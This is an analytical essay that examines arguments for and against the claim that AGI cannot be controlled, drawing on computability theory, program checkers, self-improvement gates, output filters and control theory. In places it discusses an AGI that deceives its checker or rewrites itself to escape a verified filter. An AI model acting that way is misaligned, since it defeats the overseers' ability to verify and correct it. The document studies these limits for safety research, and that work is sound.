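Ellen counts an AI as safe if the ambient conditions its operations cause stay within the range humans need to survive. Taken literally, this definition is too weak, since a machine that killed everyone but left the air and temperature unchanged would count as safe. He surely doesn't intend that, because his 2023 post is about any outcome that kills the whole species. A simpler definition of the safe set is all the states in which humanity survives.

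An impossibility proof should use a minimal standard of safety, such as human survival. If nobody can keep humans alive alongside AGI, then nobody can keep them alive, free and happy. The reverse does not follow, so a proof that uses a richer standard may not show that survival is impossible. Landry, for example, refers to alignment with human interests, and Chin and colleagues care about happiness and flourishing as well as survival. People disagree about what interests, happiness and flourishing require, which makes it much easier to show that no AI can deliver them to everybody.

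Haider argues that nobody can fully contain an AI with ethical rules written in advance, because no agreed moral code settles every dilemma. In Haider's example, a self-driving car must either hit a group of pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and perhaps injure its passengers. A utilitarian might save the larger group, while someone who believes in strict duties might refuse to harm passengers who had trusted the car. The example doesn't show that an AI without agreed ethical rules would threaten humanity's survival, since humanity survives either choice.

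People also use "safe" to mean either a good outcome or a guarantee of one. Medieval cathedrals that stayed standing were safe only in the first sense. Brcic and Yampolskiy define safety as an outcome, but add that safety work looks for worst-case guarantees, which researchers model as a game against an ideal adversary. A system that fails this test may never meet such an adversary, so its outcome could still be safe.

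### Uncontainability and convergence

Ellen's 2023 post states his two claims more exactly. The weaker claim, *uncontainability*, is that there is no way to establish a sound and valid statistical guarantee that the probability of AGI killing all humans over the long term stays below some reasonable limit. The stronger claim, *convergence*, is that this probability approaches certainty for as long as AGI persists in some form, and that the trend could not be otherwise.

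Uncontainability does not imply convergence, because it concerns what people can know rather than what will happen. If the risk were zero but nobody could show it, AGI would be uncontainable and harmless. Convergence does imply uncontainability over an unlimited horizon, because any guarantee of low risk would then be false and hence unsound.

Over a limited horizon, convergence does not imply even that. Suppose the chance of extinction is one in 100,000 every year. The cumulative chance is more than 99.99% over a million years, but only about 0.3% over 300 years. Convergence would hold, and engineers who knew the annual figure could still guarantee a risk below 1% for three centuries.

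Ellen does not always separate claims about outcomes from claims about guarantees. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* equates uncontainability with insufficiently "complete" control. The planned proof would show that AGI's internal control loop is not comprehensive enough to prevent eventual human-lethal outcomes, which is a claim about outcomes. The later work on convergence would show that an external loop, in which code has physical effects that help maintain or spread that code, is comprehensive enough to lead to those outcomes. Without the external loop, the proof would need another way to show that some of the effects the controller misses are lethal, since most of what any controller misses is harmless.

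Landry makes both claims. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, the host suggests that nobody can be 100% certain that an AI is aligned. Landry replies that the problem goes further and that the answer is to some extent unknowable with the tools involved. In the earlier interview, however, he said that misalignment is guaranteed, which would mean the answer is known to be no.

He can probably avoid the inconsistency by relying on the phrase about tools. Perhaps nobody can determine alignment by analysing a program, but an argument about what machines physically need could still settle the question. In that case, the limits on analysing programs don't help establish convergence, and the physical argument has to establish it alone.

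### The long term

Both versions of the programme's page define "long term" as into perpetuity in theory. In practice, it means over a thousand years in the older version and hundreds of years in the newer one. The change makes Ellen's task harder, because a proof that nobody can keep AGI safe for 300 years would also cover a thousand years, but not vice versa. If he succeeds, the result would also be more useful, since few governments plan a thousand years ahead.

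If "long term" means forever, the claim that AGI control must fail becomes trivial. A commenter under *Deconfusing AI and evolution* pointed out that one could also call human extinction inevitable because the second law of thermodynamics implies that usable energy eventually runs out. The important question is how long it takes. The commenter expected superintelligent AI to suppress errors so well that selection might have no measurable effect before the sun explodes.

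Ellen answered that evolution took 3.4 billion years to produce a species able to destroy itself everywhere on Earth, and that selection among machines would work much faster. He gave several reasons why it would be faster, but said that calculating the rate was "above my paygrade". Without a rate, nobody can narrow "eventually" to "within hundreds of years".

A rival definition sets the horizon at the AI's lifespan, as Rudnick did when he required a limit to last as long as the AI does. If people run an AGI for forty years and then dismantle it, they need to control it for forty years. In a reply under *The Control Problem*, Ellen wrote that the short-term behaviour builders try to program in advance does not matter for long-term safety. But such behaviour can matter, because an AGI that reliably let people dismantle it after forty years would never reach the long term, and convergence applies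 only while AGI persists.

### The claim in notation

Let *S* be the safe set and *x*ₜ the state of the world *t* years after an AGI, *a*, starts running. A control policy, *c*, is a rule for choosing actions on the basis of what the controller has observed so far. (A fence is a policy that ignores its observations.) *T* is the horizon in years, and δ is the probability of failure that people will tolerate. The risk is then

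r(c, a, T) = P(xₜ ∉ S for some t ≤ T)

This is the probability that the world leaves the safe set at least once before the horizon ends. A single exit counts as failure because extinction is permanent. For computer equipment, by contrast, engineers can accept 95% uptime.

Control succeeds if the risk is at most δ. As before, G(c, a) means that someone has a guarantee of this in advance. The main claims are now:

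| Claim | In symbols |
|---|---|
| No policy controls any AGI | ∀a ∀c r(c, a, T) > δ |
| Uncontainability | ¬∃c ∃a G(c, a) |
| Convergence, for every AGI that persists | ∀a ∀c r(c, a, T) → 1 as T → ∞ |

One also has to state which machines and policies "every" covers. Ellen means every fully autonomous AI and every method of causing anything.

The risk can only grow as the horizon gets longer, and it can only shrink as more states count as safe. Impossibility is therefore easiest to prove for a very long horizon, a demanding definition of safety and δ = 0, but a proof would matter most for a short horizon, a definition of safety that requires only survival, and a δ that people could accept. A proof for δ = 0 doesn't show that control is impossible at δ = 1%, since Rudnick's cosmic ray is enough to make the risk greater than zero.

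The table below sorts versions of the claim that nobody can control AGI, using 1% as an example of a tolerable risk.

| Status | What nobody can do | Which AI | Horizon | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Have Haider's complete control | Any | Any | Nobody has it over a dog |
| Trivial | Keep humanity alive | Any | Forever | Humanity dies out eventually without AGI too |
| Trivial | Satisfy everyone's values | Any | Any | No government does so either |
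| Trivial | Constrain it reliably | AI that counts as autonomous only if nothing reliably constrains it | Any | The definition contains the conclusion |
| Substantial | Guarantee a risk of extinction below 1% | Fully autonomous | Hundreds of years | A proof must rule out every kind of evidence that could support a guarantee |
| Substantial | Keep the risk below 1% | One specified kind, such as competing machines that copy themselves with variations | Hundreds of years | A model with measured rates could settle it |
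| Out of reach of present arguments | Keep the risk below 1% | Every fully autonomous AI | Hundreds of years | Nobody has calculated how fast selection would work, let alone for every design and policy |
| Out of reach of present arguments | Keep the risk below 1% | Every AI as capable as an educated adult, including AI that depends on people | Hundreds of years | Arguments about self-maintaining machinery do not cover dependent AI |

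## Arguments from undecidable problems

Computer scientists have undisputed proofs that no program can perform certain tasks. Several authors argue that controlling an AGI requires one of these tasks, which would make control provably impossible. Their results concern abstract programs with unlimited time and memory, so one has to check both the mathematics and how it applies to a real machine.

### The halting problem

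Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten stops after a few steps, while one that searches for an even number that is also odd never stops. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that determines in finite time, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop on that input.

Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof that no such procedure exists:

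1. Suppose that a procedure H solves the halting problem.
2. Write a program q that reads the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. Make q do the opposite. If H answers yes, q loops forever, and if H answers no, q stops at once.
4. Run q on its own text. Then q stops if and only if it does not stop.

This is a proof of negation, and it assumes only H. Most textbooks credit it to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Turing meant his machines to run forever and never discussed whether they halt. Hamkins and Nenu trace the argument to a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, though they think Turing deserves qualified credit because he supplied nearly all the ideas.

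The halting problem is undecidable because no procedure can confirm that a program runs forever in every case where it does. If a program does stop, anyone can confirm this by running it until it stops.

The theorem also does not show that any single case is undecidable, because only an infinite family of questions can be. For one program and one input, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which.

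### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting result to almost all other properties of program behaviour. His theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program does, such as whether it ever prints the letter X. It does not cover properties of the program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can determine for every program whether it has that property.

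The proof takes any program T and input I and constructs a new program that silently runs T on I and then prints X. The new program prints X if and only if T stops on I. A procedure that could always tell whether a program prints X would therefore solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

The same method works for other properties. If a program that runs forever and does nothing lacks the property, one replaces "prints X" with the behaviour of some program that has it. If the do-nothing program has the property, one uses the behaviour of a program that lacks it.

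### A perfect harm-checker

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this method to harm. They suppose that a procedure Harm(R, D) can determine whether running program R on input D would harm humans. D can include the whole state of the world. A second procedure, Control(R, D), lets R run if and only if Harm(R, D) returns no.

They then define HaltHarm, a program that runs T on I in isolation and afterwards carries out an operation stipulated to harm humans. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if and only if T stops on I. If Harm were right about every program and input, it would solve the halting problem, so no such Harm exists. As CSER pointed out in its reply, this is essentially Rice's theorem with "harms humans" as the property.

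Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from all programs to a superintelligence by adding an assumption. They say that a superintelligence and its surroundings are arbitrarily complex, so it must be able to simulate any program on any input, and its language must include at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that nobody can compute a solution to the containment problem.

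The assumption that an AGI can run any program answers the objection that builders care about one AGI, not all programs. A universal machine is a single program that can run any other program it receives as input. Deciding whether it stops on any given input is as hard as the halting problem. So one fixed AGI could give rise to an undecidable family of questions, one for each input, if it ran whatever program it received.

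But simulating a program is different from letting it act. A chemist can work through a recipe for poison on paper without poisoning anyone. A machine could simulate every program in a workspace with no connection to the outside world. It would satisfy the first half of the assumption, but the answer to Harm would be no for every input. The proof requires an AGI that carries out the harmful operation whenever the simulated program stops, and the ability to simulate programs does not imply this.

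Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable if some strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. A controller that blocks everything never lets a harmful program run, but it fails this definition because it also blocks harmless programs. The theorem therefore rules out perfectly sorting harmful programs from harmless ones, but not preventing harm by blocking some harmless programs too.

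Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods remain possible, with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". If the error rate can be made arbitrarily small, the total risk over a fixed number of decisions can fall below any tolerable limit δ. This seems at odds with the phrase "cannot be contained" in the paper's title.

### Violations and compliance

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, published in November, gives a more detailed account of what a checker can do. He imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper who decides whether each may run. The gatekeeper may read the code and take as long as he likes, but he must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle considers three rules:

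| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation, such as opening a safe | Yes | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Always answer eventually, whatever the input | No | No |

For the first rule, running the program long enough reveals any violation. But the program "solve this puzzle, then open the safe" complies if and only if the puzzle has no solution, and no procedure can confirm that for every unsolvable puzzle. The other two rules are even harder to check. If one run of a program publishes a number and another has published nothing, the second may have stopped or may only be slow. And an answer to one input doesn't show whether the program will answer the next.

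Long-term control of AGI is a "never" rule, since the world must never leave the safe set. Pérez-Acle's result explains why a good record, however long, does not prove permanent safety. But people can still confirm compliance in many particular cases. For example, a program with no instruction for opening the safe will never open it, and anyone can see this from the code.

His proof even constructs a program that a given gatekeeper fails to clear. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the gatekeeper would accept, and opens the safe if it finds one. A gatekeeper who never clears an unsafe program can never clear this one, so the search never ends, the safe stays shut, and the program is harmless even though he cannot certify it.

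This suggests an easier task for the gatekeeper than classifying every program. He needs a checkable list that contains every program he must admit and none that he must refuse. Pérez-Acle proves that he can do his job if and only if such a list exists. For example, the verifier in eBPF, a system for extending operating systems, admits only the extensions it can prove safe and rejects some harmless ones.

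### What a time limit changes

With a time limit, all three rules become decidable. To find out whether a program opens the safe within an hour, the gatekeeper can run it in isolation for an hour. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. One can write a program that runs the checker on itself and, if the verdict arrives with enough time left, does the opposite, which makes the verdict wrong.

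Real computers have finite memory, so questions about them are decidable in principle. A machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, so if it runs for more than 2^m steps without new input, it must repeat a state. But a machine with only 300 bits, enough to store about 38 letters, has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Any horizon of hundreds of years is finite, so strict undecidability does not apply to it. The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation required. In the worst case, checking 300 years of a program's behaviour takes about as many steps as the behaviour itself, so finishing early would require a much faster computer. It would also require a model of everything the program might encounter.

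Pérez-Acle tested how often ordinary programs cause such trouble. He generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. His test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if nothing forbidden had happened. To find the right answers independently, he used only programs whose behaviour he could determine with certainty, such as those that stopped or returned to an earlier state.

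Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test wrongly permitted 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test 2.9%, and a 32-step test 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. These figures may slightly understate the misses, because the programs he had to leave out could include some that misbehave very late.

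For the rule about secrets, making the tests longer stopped helping. The tests kept rejecting up to 0.37% of the compliant programs. Those rejected programs published the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds.

Pérez-Acle also tested eight checkers at eight time limits, each against a program he wrote to contradict it. The checker that used the whole time limit was right every time, while the other seven, including one that used half the limit, were wrong every time.

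An AGI is more likely than a random program to produce a program that its checker cannot settle, since it might understand the checker and have a reason to deceive it. The results for random programs therefore offer little reassurance. But a checker that is allowed to reject programs when unsure can refuse every program it cannot settle in time, including these.

### Checking an AI's changes to itself

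Similar limits apply when an AI proposes changes to itself and an automated gate accepts or rejects them. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) call such a gate reliable if it accepts only changes that improve the AI, and non-conservative if it never rejects such a change. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can be both for every possible program and change.

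The proof gives a program a score of 1 if it stops and outputs 1 on input 0, and a score of 0 otherwise. Suppose there is a perfect gate, and let p be a program that scores 0. Write a replacement, q, that runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q. (Kleene proved that programs can refer to their own text.) If the gate accepts, q outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a change that is no improvement. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement. Both cases contradict the assumption that the gate is perfect.

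Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their second theorem shows that even the easier task of finding one improvement in a list of proposals, if the list contains any, is impossible in general. They also show that adding randomness to the gate does not help. They formalised their three main theorems in Lean, a program that checks proofs, so the reasoning is secure and only its application is open to dispute.

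Either property is easy to achieve alone. A gate that rejects every change is perfectly reliable. A more useful gate accepts only changes that come with a checkable proof of improvement. Such a gate misses infinitely many improvements, so the AI might improve more slowly, but slow improvement is not a safety problem. The theorems also do not cover a gate that consults a human, because a human is not a procedure that always gives an answer, though a human would not necessarily do better.

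In the third theorem, a time limit and a finite list of proposals let the gate run every candidate up to the limit and choose one that scores better within it. The self-referring candidate is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than its time limit.

This guarantee covers only the score that the gate measures. Suppose an AI can solve ten tasks, but all too slowly for the time limit. Its measured score is 0, although its true score is 10. Each update makes the AI fast enough at one task for it to count, but unable to solve another. After five updates, the measured score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5, yet the gate was correct to approve every update by the measured score. This can happen without an adversary. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would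 reveal the loss.

### Two barriers to certification

In *No Certificate for Alignment* (March 2026), Agarwal considers a certifier that never certifies a misaligned system, never rejects an aligned one, and runs in a reasonable time however large the system is. Agarwal argues that any two of these properties are possible together, but that two independent barriers rule out all three.

One barrier is computational. Rice's theorem applies again to systems that can run any program, but Agarwal notes that deployed language models with a fixed context window and limited numerical precision do not strictly qualify. The result for ordinary neural networks is weaker. Checking a network's behaviour is NP-hard, so assuming P ≠ NP, no exact method is fast on every network, though particular networks may still be easy to check.

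The other barrier is the limited evidence that tests provide. In Agarwal's example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 respond differently only to inputs between those values, so a certifier that tests no input in that range cannot tell which system is aligned.

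But the certifier could read the threshold. The second barrier applies to certifiers that only query a system from outside, and an AI's builders have its code and parameters. Reading the parameters of a large neural network is much less informative than reading one number, so the barrier is a serious practical problem for today's systems, but it does not make certification impossible for every design.

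Agarwal also tried a method that does use the parameters, on a network with 32 hidden units. The method never issues a false certificate. It certified up to 49% of the region where the network was supposed to behave safely, and from 64% upwards it was inconclusive. A builder could then restrict the network to the certified part.

### From "no checker" to "no control"

Undecidability theorems show that no single procedure gives the right answer for every program. It doesn't follow that nobody can control any AGI, because a procedure may still work for particular programs. People still make this inference. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, a 2026 journal paper, argues from Turing's theorem and Gödel's theorems on unprovable statements that powerful enough AI models will behave unpredictably.

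CSER answered this kind of argument in 2021 with the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. The program is entirely predictable, even though the language it is written in can express every unpredictable program. CSER adds that engineers routinely reason about what their programs will do, and that writing one that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, so the builders could design an AI that runs only programs suited to those problems. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people choose what to calculate for reasons, and nobody calls them unpredictable in principle. CSER concedes that complex programs may still be very hard to predict in practice, and regards this as a major source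 of risk.

Alfonseca and colleagues tried to convey the difficulty of containment with an example that has since turned out differently. A busy beaver is the longest-running of the very simple abstract computers that have a given number of internal states and eventually stop. (Another version of the definition counts the symbols written instead.) No procedure can find the busy beaver for every number of states. When they wrote, mathematicians knew the answer only for up to four states, and about 40 five-state machines remained unsolved. Allen Brady, who had solved the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the answer for five.

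*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that a five-state, two-symbol Turing machine started on a blank tape runs for at most 47,176,870 steps if it ever stops. The proof lists 181,385,789 machines, enough to cover every relevant case, and determines whether each one stops. No universal procedure can do this for all Turing machines, but a collection of specialised procedures settled all except 13 of those listed, and those 13 received individual proofs. One of the 13 behaves chaotically for more than 10^51 steps before it settles into an endless loop. The proof assistant Coq checked the whole proof.

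The same work also shows that CSER's distinction between arbitrary and particular programs has limits. Even for some machines with six states, finding out whether they stop seems to be a hard mathematical problem. A machine with 744 states stops if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, is false, so finding out whether it stops is as hard as settling the hypothesis. Another, with 748 states, stops if and only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, it runs forever, but nobody can prove this from those axioms alone.

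A particular program can be too hard to verify, at least by particular methods. But an AGI's designers can choose which program to write, and they don't need to make its safety depend on the consistency of set theory.

### Aligned by construction

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) develop this answer in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, so they propose that builders start with components they have proved to be aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. This gives infinitely many provably aligned systems, although it leaves out many others. Other researchers who want provably safe AI have similar plans.

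Their simplest design is a filter. A second program, the judge, determines whether a model's output is acceptable. If it is not, the system replaces it with a fixed output that the judge accepts. Nobody has to understand the model or predict what it will do. The model only has to stop, so that there is an output to judge. An ordinary neural network always stops because it performs a fixed number of operations.

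An AI agent, however, typically runs a model in a loop and may never stop. Melo and colleagues therefore propose building in a counter or similar mechanism that forces the whole agent into a final state after a limited number of steps, which they compare to mortality. This approach would suit an AGI that people run for a fixed period, although each successor would need its own guarantee.

They also claim that once a system is certain to halt, its alignment becomes decidable. This is true if its inputs have a fixed length, because one could in principle try them all, but not if they can be arbitrarily long. Consider a program that receives a number n, runs T for n steps, and gives a harmful output only if T has stopped by then. The program halts on every input, but deciding whether any input leads to a harmful output requires deciding whether T halts. The filter avoids this difficulty because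 it checks each output as it is produced.

The filter's main weakness is its judge, the program that tells acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. Melo and colleagues assume that a correct judge already exists, and they say that writing one is the main practical difficulty. For an AGI that builds factories, the judge would have to assess each action's effects on the world over centuries. The filter would also need an acceptable fallback in every situation. A refusal, which a chatbot can fall back on, would not work for an aircraft's autopilot in mid-air.

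These problems are serious but not undecidable. A judge that is far too cautious could still keep people alive. The design refutes the claim that undecidability alone makes guaranteed alignment impossible, but it does not show that anyone can build a useful AGI this way.

### Leaving the verified class

The guarantee covers the system the builders verified, but an AGI that rewrites itself becomes a different program, perhaps one without the filter. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) raises this objection to Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He accepts that one can, in principle, check any fixed finite system exhaustively. But Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no procedure can do this for all finite systems at once, and an AGI's changes to itself might turn it into any of them.

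He then treats self-modification as a rule, Φ, that turns each program into its successor. He assumes that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that does nothing counts as unsafe and remains unsafe under Φ. From these assumptions, he uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can determine for every program whether Φ will preserve its safety status. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, and so is no longer general.

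The theorem is correct, but it covers programs whose present safety is unknown, and its proof relies on that uncertainty. The conclusion is about systems already known to be safe, so it doesn't follow from the theorem. The proof can be extended to known-safe systems for some update rules. Suppose an update makes a program harmful exactly if the program would ever answer a certain question. Whether it would can depend on a halting problem, even if the program is known to be safe today.

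Other rules do not cause this problem. For example, an AI could learn one new fact every day and pass all its answers through Melo and colleagues' filter, which its updates cannot alter. The AI would never stop changing, but since its first version has the filter, every later version would have it too. The theorem does not rule out such a system. Gumbau Mezquita says that his result does not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe, only that no algorithm can certify once and for all that they will stay safe.

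The reasoning about the filter is an example of a general method. Let K be a class of programs. To guarantee safety through any number of changes, it is enough to prove that the first version belongs to K, that every change the AGI can make to a member of K produces another member of K, and that every member of K is safe. For the rejoinder to succeed against every design, someone would have to prove that no such class is available for any AGI. That requires at least one of the following:

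- *Nothing can hold the AGI inside K.* Every AGI would have to be able to alter or bypass whatever restricts its changes, including a filter on separate hardware. It is not enough that such protection is difficult to build or has failed before.
- *An AGI cannot remain an AGI inside K.* Learning, maintaining itself and operating without humans would have to require changes that take it outside every class that people could prove safe. The ability to simulate any program does not require this, because a system can simulate programs behind a filter.

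Even then, leaving K would only mean that the proof of safety no longer applied. The new version might still be safe, like the harmless program that Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper cannot clear. Proving that control fails would also require showing that some later version takes the world out of the safe set within the horizon, with a probability above δ. The weaker claim that nobody can have a guarantee doesn't need that step, but proving it would require ruling out every other kind of evidence that might justify estimating the risk at below δ.

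None of the papers proves these further claims, and computability theory alone probably cannot prove them. A proof about a program holds only while the physical machine runs that program. If an AGI replaces its own hardware for centuries, the filter may develop errors, and the judge may miss effects that nobody thought to include. Whether people or machines could detect and correct such failures quickly enough depends on sensors, delays and disturbances, which Rice's theorem does not cover.

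## Limits on feedback control

Control theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with sensors, delays and disturbances, and engineers use it to keep aircraft level and reactors cool. It is closer to Ellen's thesis than Rice's theorem is because it includes impossibility theorems about physical quantities that drift out of range. These theorems often have a threshold, with control possible on one side and impossible on the other, so applying one requires finding out which side the real system is on.

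### Ellen's five steps

In *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, Ellen describes AGI control as a loop of five steps and suspects that each step has a limit.

| Step | What the controller does | Suspected limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Takes in signals from the environment and its own hardware | Local sensors miss widespread effects, and chaos can magnify differences too small to measure |
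| Model | Builds a picture of the environment from the signals | The machinery's interactions with society and nature may be too complex to model, and it cannot model code it has yet to learn |
| Simulate | Works out how effects will spread | For some processes, nothing is quicker than running them to see what happens |
| Compare | Checks the predicted effects against reference values | Different kinds of effect are hard to weigh against each other, and people disagree about the values |
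| Correct | Acts on the environment to change the outcome | Processing takes time, and local actuators may not reach widespread effects |

Ellen phrases these limits as questions for academics, such as how much information a sensor loses when it compresses its readings. Such limits would show that control is incomplete, which he already accepts. But his proof needs the premise that keeping humans alive requires more control than is available, and all five limits concern only how much is available.

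He tries to close this gap by arguing that uncontrolled effects multiply from step to step and errors can accumulate. If each step handled 90% of effects, for example, the five together would handle only about 59%. But this calculation covers only one pass through the loop. On the next pass, the sensors can detect the results of earlier mistakes and the controller can correct them.

One critic told Ellen that failures in semiconductor factories do not accumulate until everyone there is dead, because people and automated systems notice errors and fix them. Ellen replied that such factories also depend on a human economy, and nobody would run them if they harmed too many workers. Self-sufficient machinery would escape this constraint, so only its control mechanisms would keep it safe. This is a good reason to think AGI needs more control than a factory, but it does not show that the extra control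 is unattainable.

### A theorem with a threshold

A small example shows what a complete argument of this kind looks like. Let x be how far some quantity, such as a temperature, is from its ideal value. At each step the deviation doubles, the controller adds a correction u, and the surroundings add a disturbance w:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

The controller sees x exactly and chooses u between −1 and 1. The system is safe while x stays between −1 and 1.

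Suppose first that w is never larger than 0.25 in either direction. If x starts within 0.75 of zero, the controller can keep it safe forever. Doubling moves x to at most 1.5 from zero, the controller pushes it back to within 0.5, and the disturbance adds at most 0.25. So x is within 0.75 of zero again, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

If the disturbance can reach 0.6, no start can be kept safe against every possible sequence of disturbances. The proof is a proof of negation:

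1. Assume that the controller can keep some states safe forever, whatever the disturbances. Let h be the highest such state and l the lowest.
2. Start at h. Even with the strongest downward correction, a disturbance of +0.6 moves the state to 2h − 1 + 0.6. The controller must be able to keep this new state safe too, so it cannot be higher than h. Hence 2h − 0.4 ≤ h, so h ≤ 0.4.
3. The same reasoning at the other end gives l ≥ −0.4. So h and l are at most 0.8 apart.
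4. Now start at any state the controller can keep safe, and let it choose any correction. Disturbances of +0.6 and −0.6 lead to two states that are 1.2 apart. The controller must be able to keep both safe, so h and l are at least 1.2 apart.
5. This contradicts step 3, so there is no state that the controller can keep safe.

(If the states approach a highest value without reaching it, the same argument works with the limit.)

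Replacing 0.6 with d gives the threshold. Steps 2 and 3 show that h and l are at most 2(1 − d) apart, and step 4 shows they are at least 2d apart. Both can hold only if 2d ≤ 2(1 − d), so d is at most 0.5. For any d up to 0.5, the controller can keep every start within 1 − d of zero safe by the same method as for 0.25, so the threshold is exactly 0.5.

The proof compares the room that the disturbances require with the room that the controller can provide, so its conclusion depends on the numbers chosen. If the correction could reach 2, the threshold would rise to 1. If deviations halved at each step instead of doubling, disturbances of up to 0.5 would be harmless even without a controller.

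The example also shows that errors need not accumulate. Suppose the disturbance is at most 0.25 and the sensor error is at most 0.1 at every step. If the state starts within 0.45 of zero and the controller subtracts twice the reading at each step, the state stays within 0.45 of zero forever. This works even though the sensor never improves, because each new reading includes the effects of past errors.

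Above the threshold, the theorem rules out a guarantee of safety, but failure is not certain. Starting from zero, three disturbances of +0.6 in a row move x to 0.6, then 0.8, then 1.2, which is unsafe. If the disturbances instead alternate between +0.6 and −0.6, x can stay safe forever, alternating between 0.6 and −0.4.

### The viability kernel

A system's *viability kernel* is the set of states from which a controller can keep it safe forever. In the example, the kernel runs from −0.75 to 0.75 when the disturbance is at most 0.25, and is empty when the disturbance can reach 0.6. Control theorists also call it a "controlled invariant set", as in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025). *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies the same idea to guardrails for AI agents. Its "maximal safe set" contains the states, as the AI represents them, from which some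 policy can still avoid a future failure.

The kernel can be smaller than the safe set. At 0.76, the system in the example is still safe, but even with the best possible control, disturbances of +0.25 can push it to 0.77, 0.79, 0.83, 0.91 and finally 1.07, outside the safe set. Similarly, people could lose control of an AGI well before anything terrible happened.

A proof for the worst case would have to show that the world is outside the kernel once any fully autonomous AI is running. If people accept a small risk over a finite horizon, the relevant set is larger and contains every state from which some policy keeps the risk at or below δ until time T.

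Under the programme's own definition, given by Remmelt Ellen, a dynamic is insufficiently controllable if it explores some states that are both unsafe and beyond "even one fundamental limit to control". The definition does not mention a kernel, but it covers only states that the system reaches. In the example with small disturbances, the controller cannot guarantee a recovery from 0.9, but a system that starts inside the kernel never gets there. A proof must therefore show that AGI would reach the uncontrollable states despite attempts to keep it away from them.

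Failing to find a controller does not show that the kernel is empty. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* describes a method that divides a continuous system into a finite grid and computes a controller for the grid. The method sometimes misses a controller that exists, because the general problem for nonlinear systems is undecidable. It can find more controllers with a finer grid, but this takes more computation.

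### Requisite variety

The best-known candidate for a general limit is the law of requisite variety, which the psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). "Variety" means the number of different possibilities. Suppose someone sets a clock hand to any of the twelve hours, and a regulator who sees it may move it forward by zero, one or two hours. The regulator can always bring the hand to 3, 6, 9 or 12, but cannot reduce the possible final positions to fewer than four, because each can be reached from at most three starting hours, one for each move.

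If each response turns different disturbances into different outcomes, then the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby's slogan was "only variety can destroy variety", as reproduced by the Cybernetics Society. In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958), he related the law to Claude Shannon's theorem about how much error a correction channel can remove.

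The regulator's success depends on which outcomes are acceptable. It needs twelve responses if the hand must point at 12 for safety, but only three if 3, 6, 9 and 12 are all safe. The world has vastly more possible states than any controller has responses, but humans can survive in a vast number of them. To apply the law to AGI, one would have to count the disturbances that differ in ways that matter for survival.

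The law's condition can also fail. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* objects that some variety disappears without a regulator. A bacterium looking for food has only two actions, moving randomly more often or less often, yet it copes with a complicated environment. Buffering also removes variety, as when thick walls even out the temperature of a house. If the clock hand always fell to 6 by itself, the regulator would have nothing to do.

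Chin and colleagues distinguish what a controller can do (its intrinsic variety) from what it actually does (its effective variety). A powerful heater may still leave the house cold if its owner has set it never to run at full power. Timing matters too, because a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year is useless however strong the heater is.

People could use AI systems to supervise an AGI, so the small number of responses a person has is not the limit on control. A delivery company similarly leaves its drivers to deal with closed roads, and uses bonuses and rules to keep their goals close enough to its own. More freedom helps the drivers deal with surprises but gives them more ways to work against the company, while stricter rules limit what they can respond to. People who relied on AI systems to supervise an AGI would likewise depend on those systems' goals.

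### The good regulator theorem

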